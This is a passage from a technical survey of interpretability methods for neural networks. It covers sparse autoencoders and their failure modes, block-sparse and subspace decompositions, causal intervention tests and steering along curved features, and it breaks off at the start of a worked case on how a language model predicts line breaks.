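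Their own method trains an activation dictionary alongside the parts and switches each part on only when its matching latent is active. The parts have to reproduce the matrix's output, not the model's final output. Because the latents decide when a part counts as active, the parts' high scores for picking the odd one out are mostly evidence about the latents. The edits are better evidence about the weights. In GPT-2 small, inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and removing one query part and one key part from one of these heads largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. But the method does not require the parts to add up to the original matrix, so a readable part may not correspond to anything separate in the weights.

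### Recognising a wrong decomposition

A suspiciously good result is one warning sign. After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and searched for the smallest set that predicts "her", first without and then with adversarial ablations:

| Search | Parts kept | Probability with only these parts | Probability under adversarial ablation |
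|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial ablations | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts give a simple explanation, in which one route carries "female" from "princess" and another responds to the verb. They also predict the target word better than the full model does, because the search has dropped the parts that raise the scores of other words. Testing only the six parts on their own would therefore wrongly suggest that the remaining parts do not matter.

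Repeating the decomposition from another random start is a harder test. Across five runs, the closest match for a reading vector had an average cosine of 0.52, and for a writing vector 0.48. Before training, both averages were about 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way on single layers reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. A cosine of 0.52 is an angle of 59 degrees, so a reading direction from a single run is only a candidate until other runs or an intervention support it.

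A part that responds to one kind of text when v·h is positive and to an unrelated kind when it is negative probably combines two mechanisms, and a stronger penalty on frequent use may separate them. Groups of parts need a separate check because the merging rule counts only parts that are important at the same token. It can miss a query part and a key part that always work together from different positions, as the parts for "is" and "it" do.

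## Finding subspaces without labels

Probes and interchange interventions can find only the features that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large sample of hidden states, without labels or a hypothesis. But its training objective contains assumptions about what a feature is, and where those assumptions are wrong, the latents do not match the model's features.

### What an SAE minimises

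An SAE computes latent activations z from a hidden state h, then an estimate ĥ of the hidden state from those activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Each d is a decoder vector of length one. Training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer and weaker activations. Newer designs limit the activity in other ways. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token. All of them treat a feature as one direction with a strength that is never negative, and assume that only a few features are active at once and that their contributions add up.

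The penalty on activity causes a failure called *absorption*. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a unit vector a and "snake" along an orthogonal unit vector b, so that the hidden state at the word "snake" is a + b. Reconstructing this state with two latents, one for each feature, takes a total activation of 2. A single latent along (a + b)/√2 reconstructs it with an activation of 1.41, so training favours the single latent. The "starts with S" latent is then active on most words that start with S but not on "snake", so someone who uses it as a detector will find that it misses some words for no apparent reason.

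*Splitting*, where one feature is divided into several narrow latents, has the same cause and increases with dictionary size. On a circle of radius one, the sparsity penalty for representing a point halfway between two perpendicular latents is 1.41, while the penalty with a single latent aimed straight at the point is 1. Eight latents spaced evenly around the circle, with one active at a time, can account for 95% of the squared length, and twenty for 99%.

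SAE dictionaries also depend on the random seed, so two SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features are one reason, since eight latents that cover a circle would cover it just as well if they were all rotated by ten degrees. When they compared SAEs of different designs, the decoder vectors matched poorly, but the activations on inputs from a single manifold matched well.

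### Dictionaries that stay close to random

To see how much an SAE's scores depend on learning its directions, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the cosine between each decoder vector and its random starting value at 0.8 or more throughout training. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
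|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a labelled concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about an entity while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These dictionaries are less random than they sound, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, enough to give a random vector a cosine of 0.6 with any feature. Fixing the decoder vectors completely is a cleaner control. When they were fixed, the reconstructed variance fell further, to 0.58, and the editing score fell to around 0.6. Detection of labelled concepts hardly declined, because the encoder could still learn, and among so many latents a few will correlate with almost any concept.

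Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs, and recommend frozen dictionaries as a standard comparison.

They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time and some far more often than others. All four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them frequent ones, while the TopK design recovered 43%. This is a severe test because recovering k active directions out of n takes about k log(n/k) dimensions, which here is about 100, as many as the data has. Still, the directions were recoverable when all were equally frequent, since the TopK SAE then found 99.9% of them, though the other three found almost none.

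### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can reconstruct a curved feature accurately without any latent that corresponds to it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which latents can cover a manifold:

- In *capture*, one small group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a set error. The group has at most as many latents as the manifold has ambient dimensions, so two for a flat circle.
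- In *shattering*, each latent is active on its own stretch of the manifold, and the stretches hardly overlap.
- In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point and their stretches overlap heavily, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

They prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction under three conditions. The dictionary must contain k latents that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, all cosines between decoder vectors must be below 1/(2k − 1), and an ideal sparse decoder must replace the trained encoder. For a circle, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3. Two neighbours among eight latents spaced evenly around the circle have a cosine of 0.71, so the theorem does not cover a dictionary that has split the circle this way.

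To see what training does, they built artificial data from 48 manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same average size. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, 3 to 25 of them active at a time. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only the activations of the few latents whose decoder vectors best fitted it and checked how much of the manifold's true contribution remained.

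The score peaked with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents were active at every point. Even at the peak, the latents can't fully capture the manifolds, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average, too many for four latents to reconstruct at once.

In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs (standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They used prompts about dates, colours, temperatures, ages and several other continuous properties. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's ambient dimension, and then levelled off. This pattern is called dilution. Among the latents for calendar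 years, some were active on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected only one of these latents could describe it correctly without learning that the model places years along a curve.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

If the latents of a manifold are scattered through the dictionary, one can try to group them afterwards. Engels and colleagues used the cosine between decoder vectors, but this can easily miss such groups because latents that capture a manifold may be orthogonal to one another, and latents on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine of −1.

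Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active. Simple counts of joint activity are a poor guide, because some latents are active almost everywhere and others coincide only through a third. They therefore fit an *Ising model*, which physicists devised for magnets whose atoms point up or down. Let s_i be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is

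p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The number h_i absorbs how often latent i is active in general. The *coupling* J_ij measures how strongly i and j go together when all other latents are held fixed. With a coupling of 0.5, the odds that i is active are e² (about 7.4) times higher when j is active than when it is not, and with −0.5 they are 7.4 times lower. Suppose A and C each have a coupling of 0.5 with B and none with each other, and each is active half of the time. A and C will still have a correlation of 0.21, but their coupling is zero.

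Captured manifolds should produce small groups of latents with positive couplings. Shattered manifolds should produce large groups with negative couplings, because one latent replaces another along the curve. Diluted manifolds give a mixture of signs. Since both signs can indicate a shared manifold, the method clusters latents by the absolute value of their couplings. It then uses PCA to check that the activations within each cluster vary in only a few dimensions.

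Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures in a very small test of nine latents, the three best each for days, colours and temperature. The Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given that another is active separated the three manifolds best, while decoder cosines failed to separate them. Applied to a whole dictionary of 32,768 latents, the method recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings. Direct association is also a problem, because "December" and "Christmas" would have a positive coupling even if the model stored them as separate features.

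### Switching on whole blocks of directions

A *block-sparse featurizer* builds the groups into the dictionary before training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the hidden state as

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …,

where each D is now a block of b directions and each z a list of b numbers. In two of their three versions, only the k blocks with the largest |z| stay on, and training minimises |h − ĥ|² alone. The length |z| measures how strongly a feature is present, and the position within the block gives its value. The numbers may be negative, because with a ReLU two perpendicular directions would cover only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, since rotating them changes neither the lengths nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to a block's contributions before they interpret it.

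On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97% of a manifold's variance, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks also described the hidden states in fewer bits at the same accuracy. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to list what is active. Listing 64 active latents out of 32,768 takes 664 bits, while listing 16 active blocks out of 8,192, each with four directions, takes 164 bits.

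In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun use the *stable rank* to measure how much of a block the model fills. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. In DINOv3 it averaged about three, even when blocks had 16 directions, and rarely exceeded four.

The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, so this result does not mean that most visual features fit in four dimensions. For example, InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has well-known neurons that each respond to curves of one orientation. A single block covered all orientations, and its first three harmonics held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Three harmonics need six dimensions, but if each harmonic's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions, the stable rank is only 3.4. The second harmonic also explains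 why some of these neurons respond again when the curve is turned by 180 degrees.

Other blocks in DINOv3 varied with physical properties of a scene. When Fel and colleagues moved an artificial sun around twelve computer-generated objects, one block's strength tracked how much light reached the object, and another's tracked the amount of shadow.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the method independently on 128 artificial features, half of them straight and half curved. The table gives the average share of a feature's variance that each method recovered:

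| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, without grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped by a PCA-based method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks of three directions | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation, like Ising couplings, removes indirect links, which may be why it held up better on correlated features. Blocks did best but still split some features, almost always between two nearly orthogonal blocks. Each feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits depend on the random start. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and increasing the number of active blocks from four to eight split every feature. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

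When features are small, a fixed block size has the opposite problem of combining them, with up to three straight features ending up in one block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, but training failed to match features to blocks of the right size under all four selection rules. In real vision models, most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to remove several blocks at once to see an effect.

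There is little evidence on language models. The experiments above used vision and image-generation models, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies blocks to models that control robots. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is a poor match for language if applied directly. A related method assigns each hidden state to a mixture of subspaces instead of adding them. In Bhalla and colleagues' Llama experiments, it reconstructed only about 55% of the variance, compared with about 85% for most SAEs.

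### Dividing the whole space into orthogonal parts

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the hidden space once, for all inputs. They rotate every hidden state with an orthogonal matrix R and cut the rotated coordinates into groups, one for each subspace. Training adjusts R to minimise

the average over states n of Σ_s |ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥ_n*⁽ˢ⁾|,

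where ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of state n in subspace s, and n* is the state whose part lies nearest to it.

Suppose one subspace holds the day of the week and another holds the month. The correct division gives 7 different points in one subspace and 12 in the other, so in a sample of 50 states, nearly every state would exactly match another in each subspace. A division that mixes the two variables gives 84 different points in each subspace, and only about 44% of the states would have a match. Short distances to neighbours therefore suggest that a subspace holds one variable. The objective roughly minimises the statistical dependence between subspaces.

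The method sets the sizes of the subspaces by merging smaller ones. It starts with subspaces of 32 dimensions each and periodically estimates the mutual information between pairs. It merges a pair if the estimate, divided by the pair's total number of dimensions, exceeds a threshold. In four layers of GPT-2 small, this left 11 to 13 subspaces per layer.

Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on two tasks whose mechanisms in GPT-2 small earlier researchers had traced. One is the Mary and John task. In the other, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For five pieces of information, such as the starting year, they swapped each subspace in turn and measured the effect on the answer. The *Gini coefficient* of these effects is 0 when all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 when only one matters. They regard values above 0.6 as good.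 A single large subspace could hold everything and score well, so they also divided each effect by the subspace's dimension and by its variance. Averaged over the five tests, the scores are:

| Gini coefficient of | Learned partition | Clusters of SAE latents | Principal components | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Effect per dimension | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
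| Effect per unit of variance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The partition's advantage over clustered SAE latents comes almost entirely from the two adjusted scores. Its scores are also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings on these same tests, and the worst setting averaged 0.52. The clearest individual result is for the starting year, where swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the next most effective subspace.

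They also tried larger models on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature". Qwen 2.5 1.5B repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%, apparently by removing the stored fact. A different 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying from the prompt.

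### Can subspaces be orthogonal if features overlap?

Huang and Hahn argue that an orthogonal partition is compatible with superposition because features overlap inside the subspaces. GPT-2 small probably has thousands of features, but its 768 dimensions have room for at most 24 orthogonal subspaces of 32 dimensions, so features have to share subspaces. The subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob, so the directions for those names can overlap with little interference. Features that often occur together, such as the subject's name and its position, should be in separate subspaces.

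A small network trained on two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature in each group active at a time, gave each group its own orthogonal subspace. But when each group was active on only a quarter of the inputs, the subspaces began to overlap. In another network with too few dimensions for its four groups, the two largest groups shared dimensions. Superposition helps when features are rare and dimensions are scarce, so the subspaces stop being orthogonal where the theory predicts the most overlap.

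Each description may be right for a different kind of information. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Huang and Hahn found subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Every token has these properties, so there is little benefit in having them share dimensions. Thousands of specialised variables, such as the last move in a chess game, matter on very few tokens and cannot each have their own subspace. An orthogonal partition has to put many of them in the same subspace or split them across several. This would explain why some of Huang and Hahn's subspaces changed meaning with the context.

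### Choices and warning signs

Although none of these methods needs labels, each requires choices that can determine the result:

| Method | Choices before training | Signs of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Number of latents, level of sparsity | Latents divide up neighbouring values or differ between runs, or a frozen dictionary scores as well |
| SAE with grouping | Also the measure of similarity and the clustering method | Groups contain separate concepts that occur together, or do not vary in a few dimensions |
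| Block-sparse featurizer | Number of blocks, number active, size of each | Two blocks each hold part of one feature, or one block contains several unrelated lines |
| Orthogonal partition | Smallest subspace, threshold for merging | A swap's effect is spread over many subspaces, or a subspace changes meaning with the context |

Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved whenever they added blocks, let more of them be active or made them larger, so better reconstruction doesn't show that these settings were right. It is more informative to retrain with a different block size or random start and check whether the same subspace appears again.

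## Testing whether the mechanism uses the subspace

The search methods described so far nearly always return some subspace, even when no mechanism in the model uses it. To check a candidate, we change the hidden state inside the subspace and outside it, and compare the effects. Let P be the projector onto the subspace and μ the average hidden state on the task's inputs. The two basic edits are

remove: h − P(h − μ)

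keep only: μ + P(h − μ).

The first replaces the part of the hidden state inside the subspace with its average. The second does this to everything else.

If the claim is about a single mechanism, such as one attention head in layer 20, only that head should receive the edited state. Editing the residual stream changes the input to every later layer, so a different head could change the answer. It is best to measure the head's output first, then the model's answer.

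### Five tests

| Test | Pass | Fail | Other explanation for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace | The behaviour gets worse | Little changes | Another subspace holds a copy |
| Keep only the subspace | The behaviour survives | The behaviour disappears | The mechanism needs a second input as well |
| Do both with random subspaces | Removal does little harm, and keeping only the random subspace preserves little | The effects match the candidate's | The task is sensitive to any edit of this size |
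| Edit the feature's value | The mechanism's output changes as predicted and unrelated behaviour stays the same | Other behaviour changes too | The subspace also contains parts of other features |
| Repeat on new words and templates | The effects are about as large | The effects shrink | The model handles the new inputs in another way |

The first two tests can disagree. Suppose a model stores whether the subject is plural along two directions, each with the value 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and a head treats the subject as plural when the two values add up to more than 1. Setting the first direction to its average of 0.5 gives sums of 1.5 and 0.5, so the head still gets every sentence right. The direction therefore fails the removal test even though the head reads it. It passes the second test, because keeping it and setting the other direction to its average gives the same two sums.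 Only removing both directions impairs the head.

To put such results on a common scale, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the ratio

f = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

Here m is the model's preference for one answer over another, measured with part of the model kept, with nothing kept and with the full model. A ratio of 0 means the kept part contributes nothing, and 1 means it reproduces the full preference. A ratio of 1.4 means the edit removed something that normally reduces the preference, so it is not better than 1. Mueller and colleagues apply the ratio to sets of model components, but it works equally well for subspaces.

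### A fair random subspace

A random subspace of the same dimension usually contains much less variance than the candidate. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 10 along each of 10 dimensions and 1 along each of the other 90. The variance along a random direction then averages 1.9. If the candidate direction has a variance of 6, removing it changes the hidden states about three times as much, in squared distance, as removing the random one, and could do more damage for that reason alone.

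One remedy is to build the control from differences between randomly paired hidden states, which tend to lie along the directions in which real states vary. In this example, the average variance along them is between 5 and 6. A k-dimensional control can be built by making k such differences orthogonal and keeping only the sets whose total variance is close to the candidate's.

### Choosing the dimension

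As with DAS, a reasonable dimension k is the smallest one beyond which the effect on held-out inputs stops rising. Plotting the effect against k for random subspaces as well shows whether the candidate's curve levels off clearly above theirs. The curves must meet at full dimension, where every subspace is the whole hidden state, so a large effect at a large k is weak evidence that the mechanism uses the candidate subspace.

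The curve can also level off because the measure has reached its maximum. Once a swap changes the top answer on every input, adding dimensions cannot raise the success rate, although it may still shift the probabilities. If the curve levels off below the effect of swapping the whole state, the subspace is missing part of what produces that effect.

### A router and a value slot

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report most of these controls in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Their prompts give an object one colour in reality and another in a different context, such as a painting, a belief, a dream, the past or a hypothetical. For example, a prompt might say that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then end by mentioning the cup again. They propose that the model stores each colour in a *value slot* and that a separate subspace, the *router*, determines which context's colour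 the model gives.

They used DAS to find the router in Qwen 2.5 3B and measured how often a swap changed the answer to the painting's colour:

| Subspace swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58% |
| Difference of means | 58% |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 88% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 97% |
| DAS, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions | 100% |

The first row is the *leakage baseline*, the success rate of a swap that targets nothing. Without it, the 58% for the difference of means would look like partial success. Steele and colleagues say that their swap inserts such a large vector that the colour leaks through along any direction. Measuring the rate with no swap would show how much of the 58% comes from inputs where the model already favours the painting's colour.

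A random-direction baseline needs more than one direction. In one experiment that steered by adding vectors, three random directions of the same length gave success rates from 2% to 57%. Twenty random directions gave rates from 16% to 58%, and the difference of means, at 48%, fell within that range.

The DAS curve levels off at four dimensions, but this does not show whether the subspace holds the context or the colour. Four colours differ in only three dimensions, so a subspace that held the colour could produce a similar curve. The swap in Qwen is also late, at layer 34 of 36, where the state may already contain the answer. The results from Pythia 2.8B and Falcon3 3B are harder to explain this way, because one dimension was enough and the swaps came a little past the middle of each model. Swapping from a source whose own colour differs from the predicted answer would distinguish the two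 explanations.

### A double dissociation

To test specificity, Steele and colleagues added a rule: blue and green objects go to Anna, red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour that the model reports and another to change the person it names, then measured both effects of each:

| Subspace trained to change | Qwen: colour | Qwen: person | Falcon3: colour | Falcon3: person |
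|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The person | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

This pattern is a *double dissociation*, meaning that each edit changes its own target much more than the other target. A single dissociation would be weaker evidence, because one of the two answers might be harder to change. The result is clear in Qwen but only partial in Falcon3, where changing the colour also changed the person about half the time. Pythia could not apply the rule, so the test provides no evidence about it.

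Steele and colleagues conclude that the colour a model reports and the colour it reasons with occupy different subspaces. In Qwen, though, the subspace attributed to reasoning might hold the final answer, "Anna" or "Ben", rather than the colour that led to it. Repeating the test at earlier layers would help settle this.

They also tested whether a router trained on one kind of context works on the others. Their transfer index is 0 if the router does no better than a random subspace of the same dimension and 1 if it does as well as it does on its own context. Before the experiment, they set 0.7 as the threshold for calling the router shared. With eight dimensions, the average index was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3, though individual runs fell below 0.7 in Qwen and Falcon3. In another test, a subspace trained on the past changed answers about the future in 81 to 90% of cases,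 compared with 27 to 33% for random subspaces.

### Hidden states the model never produces

All of these tests rely on the edited state resembling one the model could reach by itself. A swap can produce a state that doesn't, even when both inputs are ordinary. On the circle of weekdays, which has radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Copying only Monday's first coordinate into Wednesday gives (1, 0.97), which is about 1.4 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping single coordinates eventually produces points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes. It also measured how far interventions using DAS, mean differences and SAEs shift hidden states away from natural ones.

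Some shifts are harmless, because later layers ignore the directions in which they occur. Others make the model reach the expected answer by a route it never normally takes. In the paper's example, a network has three units,

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

and it chooses class A if their sum is above zero. Class A inputs have the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

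| Hidden state | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two class A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the difference turns both class B inputs into class A, but the first changes class only through u₃, a unit that is never active on a natural input. In the last row, the mean of two class A states is not in class A. Replacing part of a hidden state with its average can therefore do damage unrelated to the information removed.

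An edit can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. When the paper adds a third class and a context signal to this network, the first edited state switches to the third class once the signal exceeds 0.75, while natural states switch only above 1.25. A test that kept the signal below 0.75 would miss the difference.

As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty to DAS training that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a small artificial task, this reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while swap accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 runs, subspaces whose swaps stayed closer to natural states transferred better to new classes. The penalty lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, so it is still worth checking which neurons become active only after the edit.

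### Straight lines and curved paths

Steering has the same problem when a feature lies on a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100, the hidden states for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

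Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Going halfway along the straight line from the average state for 300 to the one for 700 made the predictions much too spread out. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two output distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Following a smooth curve through the average states for the means in between kept the standard deviation close to 100.

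They also steered with probes. A probe identified the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, but moving the state along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 again widened the predictions. A path that followed the probes' changing directions preserved the spread only between about 300 and 500. They also could not reconstruct the states for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the standard deviation. An edit of the mean that works at a standard deviation of 100 may therefore need refitting at 50.

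Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the same comparison in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted one curve to the average hidden states and another to the model's normal output probabilities. They then measured how far steering took the output p from the nearest point q on the second curve, using the distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). Totals along the path, where lower is closer to normal output, were:

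| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Probability moved from one day to the next in order along the curve. It jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

Part of this advantage comes from how the curved path is constructed. Between Tuesday and Friday, it passes through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday, from which the model normally outputs "Wednesday" and "Thursday". Straight segments joining the same averages might do nearly as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the model uses a smooth curve rather than a list of points.

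In a second, more informative experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues started from a normal sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the states they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages the match was poorer, with 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. The search was confined to 32 of the dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, so it could not have found a solution outside them.

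They also applied the specificity test to the two coordinates of a two-dimensional feature, using a model given random walks on a 5-by-5 grid of words. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted column and left the row nearly the same, and moving along the other did the reverse.

### A ladder of claims

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The tests support different levels:

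| Level | Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the hidden state | Any probe, with the usual controls |
| 2. Readable | A stated kind of decoder recovers the value to within a stated error | Held-out error of, for example, a linear probe |
| 3. Identified | The method has found the feature's own directions, apart from order, sign and scale | Agreement between separate runs, and recovery of known directions in artificial data |
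| 4. Substitutable | A reconstruction can replace the hidden state without changing behaviour | Keeping only the subspace |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route | Removal and swaps, compared with matched random subspaces and limited to the mechanism's input |
| 6. Mechanistically faithful | The explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | New inputs, new combinations of edits and predicted dissociations |

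The levels are not a strict sequence. A swap can change behaviour without identifying a direction, since DAS may return a mixture of several features. A swap can also produce the right answer through a dormant direction, which does not meet level 5 because the model does not normally use that route. Random subspaces are a control for levels 4 and 5.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser ladder from causal inference, with refusal as its example. On the first rung, a probe that predicts refusal shows only that refusal is decodable at that layer. On the second, an edit that makes the model refuse shows that editing there changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks. The third rung concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt under a different edit. Anyone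 can test a given edit by rerunning the prompt, so the difficulty is predicting the effects of edits that nobody has run.

### How the methods rank

Shared benchmarks mostly test level 5. In *MIB*, researchers submit a subspace or a set of latents for a named variable, and the benchmark scores how often swapping it gives the predicted answer. Part of the test data is private, and on some tasks it contains words absent from the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added results from RAVEL, which tests whether a method can separate a city's country, continent and language. Swapping the whole hidden state changes all three at once, so RAVEL tests specificity.

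The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer, in per cent. "Answer position" is where the right option stands in a multiple-choice question, and "carry" is the carried digit in two-digit addition:

| Method | Country | Continent | Language | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 53 | 62 | 57 | 68 | 45 |
| Selected SAE latents | 57 | 72 | 57 | 65 | 55 |
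| Selected principal components | 54 | 74 | 57 | 74 | 56 |
| Selected single coordinates | 59 | 80 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| DAS | 64 | 83 | 70 | 91 | 65 |
| DAS with a tanh function | 79 | 89 | 79 | – | 65 |
| DAS with a small neural network | 78 | 89 | 79 | 94 | – |

DAS beats every method that selects from ready-made directions, and SAE latents do no better than single coordinates of the hidden state. DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the same kind of score that the benchmark reports. As with Dalton's failed search, the low scores for the carry may mean the model has no carry variable.

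The last two rows come from one team. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may learn to compute the variable itself, and call for more controls. The simpler tanh version did about as well on RAVEL, so the extra network does not explain the gain there.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the hidden space into regions and gives each region its own local directions. On RAVEL and the multiple-choice task, this method consistently beat the other methods that learn their directions without labels and often came close to supervised ones. It needed labelled pairs to select the relevant directions, and the scores come from the public validation data rather than the private test set.

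## A worked case: how a model decides to break a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have newlines that keep each line within a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, predicts those newlines. The study uses most of the methods described so far, and the kind of evidence changes from step to step.

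### Why the model has to count

The main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters whose last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, so eight are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should predict a newline. If the element were number 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

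A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't contain the tokens' lengths. It has to learn how long each token is, add up the characters since the last newline, and work out the line width from earlier lines. Then it has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word, which it has not yet written.

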